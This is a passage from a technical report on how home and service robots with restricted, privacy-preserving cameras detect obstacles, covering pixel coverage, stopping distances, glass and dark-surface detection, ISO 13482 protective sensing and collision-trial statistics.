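| Stopping for walls, furniture and people | Works with lidar or depth, except on difficult surfaces |
| Stopping at stairs | Works with cliff sensors |
| Noticing contact | Works with a bumper |
| Telling a person from furniture | Often works with depth, from body shape |
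| Avoiding a cable | Unreliable, because many depth sensors miss thin objects |
| Telling pet waste from a toy | Unreliable, but the robot can avoid every lump |
| Detecting glass | Needs another sensor, such as radar or ultrasound |

A robot that avoids every lump leaves more of the floor dirty, which some owners may accept in return for privacy.

### Obstacles smaller than a pixel

At 1 metre, each pixel of a 16-pixel-wide image with a 60-degree field of view spans about 7 centimetres, so a 5-centimetre toy is smaller than a pixel. The table applies the pixel-coverage formula to the toy, a charging cable and the test objects from the park.

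| Obstacle | Width | 16-pixel image, 1 m | 16-pixel image, 30 cm | 640-pixel image, 1 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squatting child | 30 cm | 4.2 pixels | 13.9 | 166 |
| Standing child, upper body | 12 cm | 1.7 | 5.5 | 67 |
| Toy | 5 cm | 0.7 | 2.3 | 28 |
| Hiking pole | 2 cm | 0.3 | 0.9 | 11 |
| Grill leg | 1.1 cm | 0.2 | 0.5 | 6 |
| Charging cable | 0.5 cm | 0.1 | 0.2 | 3 |

An object smaller than a pixel still affects the image. If a black toy 5 centimetres square falls entirely within one pixel, it covers about half of that pixel's area and darkens it noticeably. But a stain or a shadow could darken the pixel just as much, so the robot cannot tell from a single image whether the dark pixel shows a toy, a stain or a shadow.

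Driving closer normally helps, because the toy covers more than two pixels at 30 centimetres. A distance-to-resolution policy can cancel this benefit. If the robot switches to 8×8 pixels at 45 centimetres, each pixel spans 6.5 centimetres, almost as much as at 1 metre with 16×16. The labels also get worse at the lower resolution. On pictures containing private items, versions of Huang and colleagues' colour-only network had an mIoU of 0.27 at 16×16 and 0.16 at 8×8.

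### How far the robot travels before it reacts

A robot keeps moving while its software analyses an image. At speed *v*, with a processing time *t* and a braking deceleration *a*, it travels

v·t + v²/(2·a)

before it stops. The Bonn network that combines depth with 16×12 colour takes 0.37 seconds per image. At 0.5 metres per second, the robot covers 18.5 centimetres in that time. The colour-only network takes 0.057 seconds, or about 3 centimetres of travel. If the robot brakes at 1 metre per second squared, it needs another 12.5 centimetres, which brings the totals to 31 and 15 centimetres.

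A cat may also run into view just after the camera has taken a picture. If the software handles one image at a time, the cat does not appear in the results until the next image has been processed, so the delay almost doubles. The stopping distance then rises to about 50 centimetres with the slower network and 18 with the faster one. To be sure of stopping within 30 centimetres, the robot could drive at no more than 0.33 metres per second with the slower network, or 0.67 with the faster one.

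These delays matter only if the robot waits for the labels before it brakes. A depth sensor provides distances before the labelling starts, so the robot can brake at once for anything too close and then use the label to decide how to get past it.

### Glass, dark surfaces, thin legs and overhangs

Distance sensors can also miss obstacles such as glass. Lidar can detect glass from reflections at particular angles, according to *Enhancing Glass Surface Reconstruction via Depth Prior for Robot Navigation* (2026), but at other angles the beam may pass through, so the sensor measures the distance to the wall behind. The robot's map then shows a closed glass door as open space.

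A camera can help a robot find a glass door. *GlassGuard* (Guo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a neural network to outline glass in colour images. It then searches the nearby lidar points for straight structures, such as window frames, and uses them to propose positions for the pane. It rejects a position if the pane's direction would not match the edges of the glass in the image. This check matters because a 3-metre pane placed 10 degrees off would be half a metre out of position at its far end, and could block a doorway on the map. *GlassGuard* also removes a pane from the map if the robot later detects clear floor where the pane should be.

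Over 2.1 kilometres of driving in nine large scenes, the map covered 82 per cent of the glass with an ordinary camera view and 85 per cent with a panoramic one. The best competing method covered 61 per cent. These figures don't measure how often the robot hit glass. The method also needs a picture clear enough to outline the glass, which a 16×16 camera is unlikely to provide.

Radar can detect glass without a picture because glass strongly reflects radar waves. *GlassFormer* (Grover, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) compares the distance measured by a small radar with a depth image. If the radar detects a surface at 1 metre but the depth sensor measures 3 metres or nothing, the robot is probably facing glass. The table shows how well different inputs outlined the glass, measured by mIoU.

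| Input | Good light | Low light |
|---|---|---|
| Colour only (SegFormer) | 0.88 | 0.49 |
| Radar and depth mask | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| Colour with the radar and depth mask | 0.88 | 0.59 |

In good light, nearly all the useful information came from colour. In low light, the rough mask from radar and depth was better than colour alone. But a robot does not need an exact outline to stop. The radar gives one distance for a beam about 40 degrees wide, which spans 73 centimetres at 1 metre. That is enough to warn of a glass door ahead, but too coarse to steer through a gap beside it. The radar also could not measure distances below 30 centimetres, so the robot would need a bumper or an ultrasonic sensor for anything closer.

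Dark surfaces are harder to detect because they return little light. One standard for laser scanners uses a black test material that returns 1.8 per cent of the light, similar to black corduroy, and a white one that returns 80 to 90 per cent. The light returned by a matt surface falls with the square of the distance, so a sensor that can only just detect the white material at 10 metres would detect the black one only within about 1.5 metres.

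Thin legs can fall between laser beams. A scanner that takes one reading per degree leaves gaps of 3.5 centimetres at 2 metres, so it can miss a 2-centimetre chair leg until the robot moves or gets closer. A typical safety scanner also measures distance in a single plane, as Jacobs explains in *Safety Requirements for Industrial and Service Robots*, so it can miss overhangs. A scanner 20 centimetres above the floor detects a table's legs but not its top. A robot vacuum can drive underneath, but a tall reception robot would hit the edge. A depth camera that covers the robot's full height could prevent this without recording colour.

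### What ISO 13482 asks of protective sensing

ISO 13482 is the main international safety standard for robots that help people in daily life. The current edition, *Robots and robotic devices* (2014), focuses on mobile servants, robots that physically assist a person, and robots that carry people. It requires makers to reduce risks first through safe design, then through protective measures, and finally through information for the user. Safe design comes first because it is likely to keep working, whereas protective measures can fail and people may not follow instructions. For a robot with restricted vision, this order favours low speed, weak motors and soft covers over more advanced image analysis.

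Protective sensing belongs to the second step. The standard defines a "safeguarded space" as one in which the robot must react if it detects a person, a pet or property that needs protection. The robot can change course, slow down, limit its force or stop. The definition does not depend on the type of sensor, and the robot does not have to identify the person.

The robot's reaction also has to be reliable. Engineers rate safety functions from *a* to *e*, with *e* for those that least often fail dangerously. An early draft of the standard, which Jacobs describes, specified level *e* for collision avoidance on larger robots that carry people, with the caveat that sensors might not be able to achieve it. These were not the final values, but they show why makers may leave a sensor out of their formal safety case. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes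 a robot whose formal safety case leaves out even its onboard lidar stop, which serves only as an extra. The case relies on an emergency stop button and a light curtain, which is a row of beams across the open side of the workspace and isn't something a home has.

On a robot like the Angsa, blurring the camera's colour image would not affect the bumper, but it could still cause more collisions because a bumper reacts only after contact. The choice of test objects also matters. Memmesheimer and colleagues had to design their own because existing ones represented adult legs but not children or walking poles.

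A revision of ISO 13482 will cover service robots more generally. ISO's *Robotics*, a 2024 draft, has separate sections on sensing objects and sensing the floor, and another on cyber security and data privacy. By mid-2026, a final draft was in the approval phase.

### Goals reached and collisions not counted

The Bonn trials do not show whether a robot with restricted vision collides more often. In the 16×16 experiment, which used only the colour camera, a run could count as a success even if the robot brushed against a chair. Huang and colleagues did not report contacts in that experiment or in the ones with depth.

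Even if 40 independent trials had produced no collisions, the true collision rate could still have been as high as 7 per cent. Showing that the rate is below 1 per cent would take about 300 trials without a collision.

The missing figures matter less for a robot that also has lidar or depth sensing, since the colour camera's resolution does not affect how well those sensors measure distance. However, they miss some obstacles, and it is unclear how well the robot would avoid these with a low-resolution camera. A trial could test this by leaving cables, small toys and a glass door in the robot's way, keeping its distance sensors on, and comparing the number of contacts with sharp and 16×16 colour images.

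### Keeping a sharp camera on the robot

The need to detect cables, pet waste and glass is the best reason to keep a full-resolution camera. If the robot deletes each image after analysing it and never uploads any, it can avoid these hazards without sharing pictures of the home. GlassGuard runs on board, using a glass-detection network shrunk to need about a third less memory.

As with redaction, an intruder who controls the robot could copy the images before the robot deletes them, and a software update could start uploading them. Here too, a maker could reduce both risks by processing the images on a separate chip that sends out only distances and a few labels, such as "cable" or "glass". The owner would then lose remote video, which is one reason some people buy a robot with a camera.

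Designers could also limit how much of the room the camera sees. Suppose a robot vacuum's camera sits 10 centimetres above the floor and tilts down so that the top edge of its view is horizontal. It would never record anything higher than 10 centimetres, so it could not see the face of anyone standing or sitting on a chair. In an image 384 pixels wide, a charging cable 30 centimetres away would still be more than five pixels thick. The camera would still see feet, dropped letters and a child lying on the floor. It would also miss most of a glass door, so the robot would still need radar or ultrasound to detect it.
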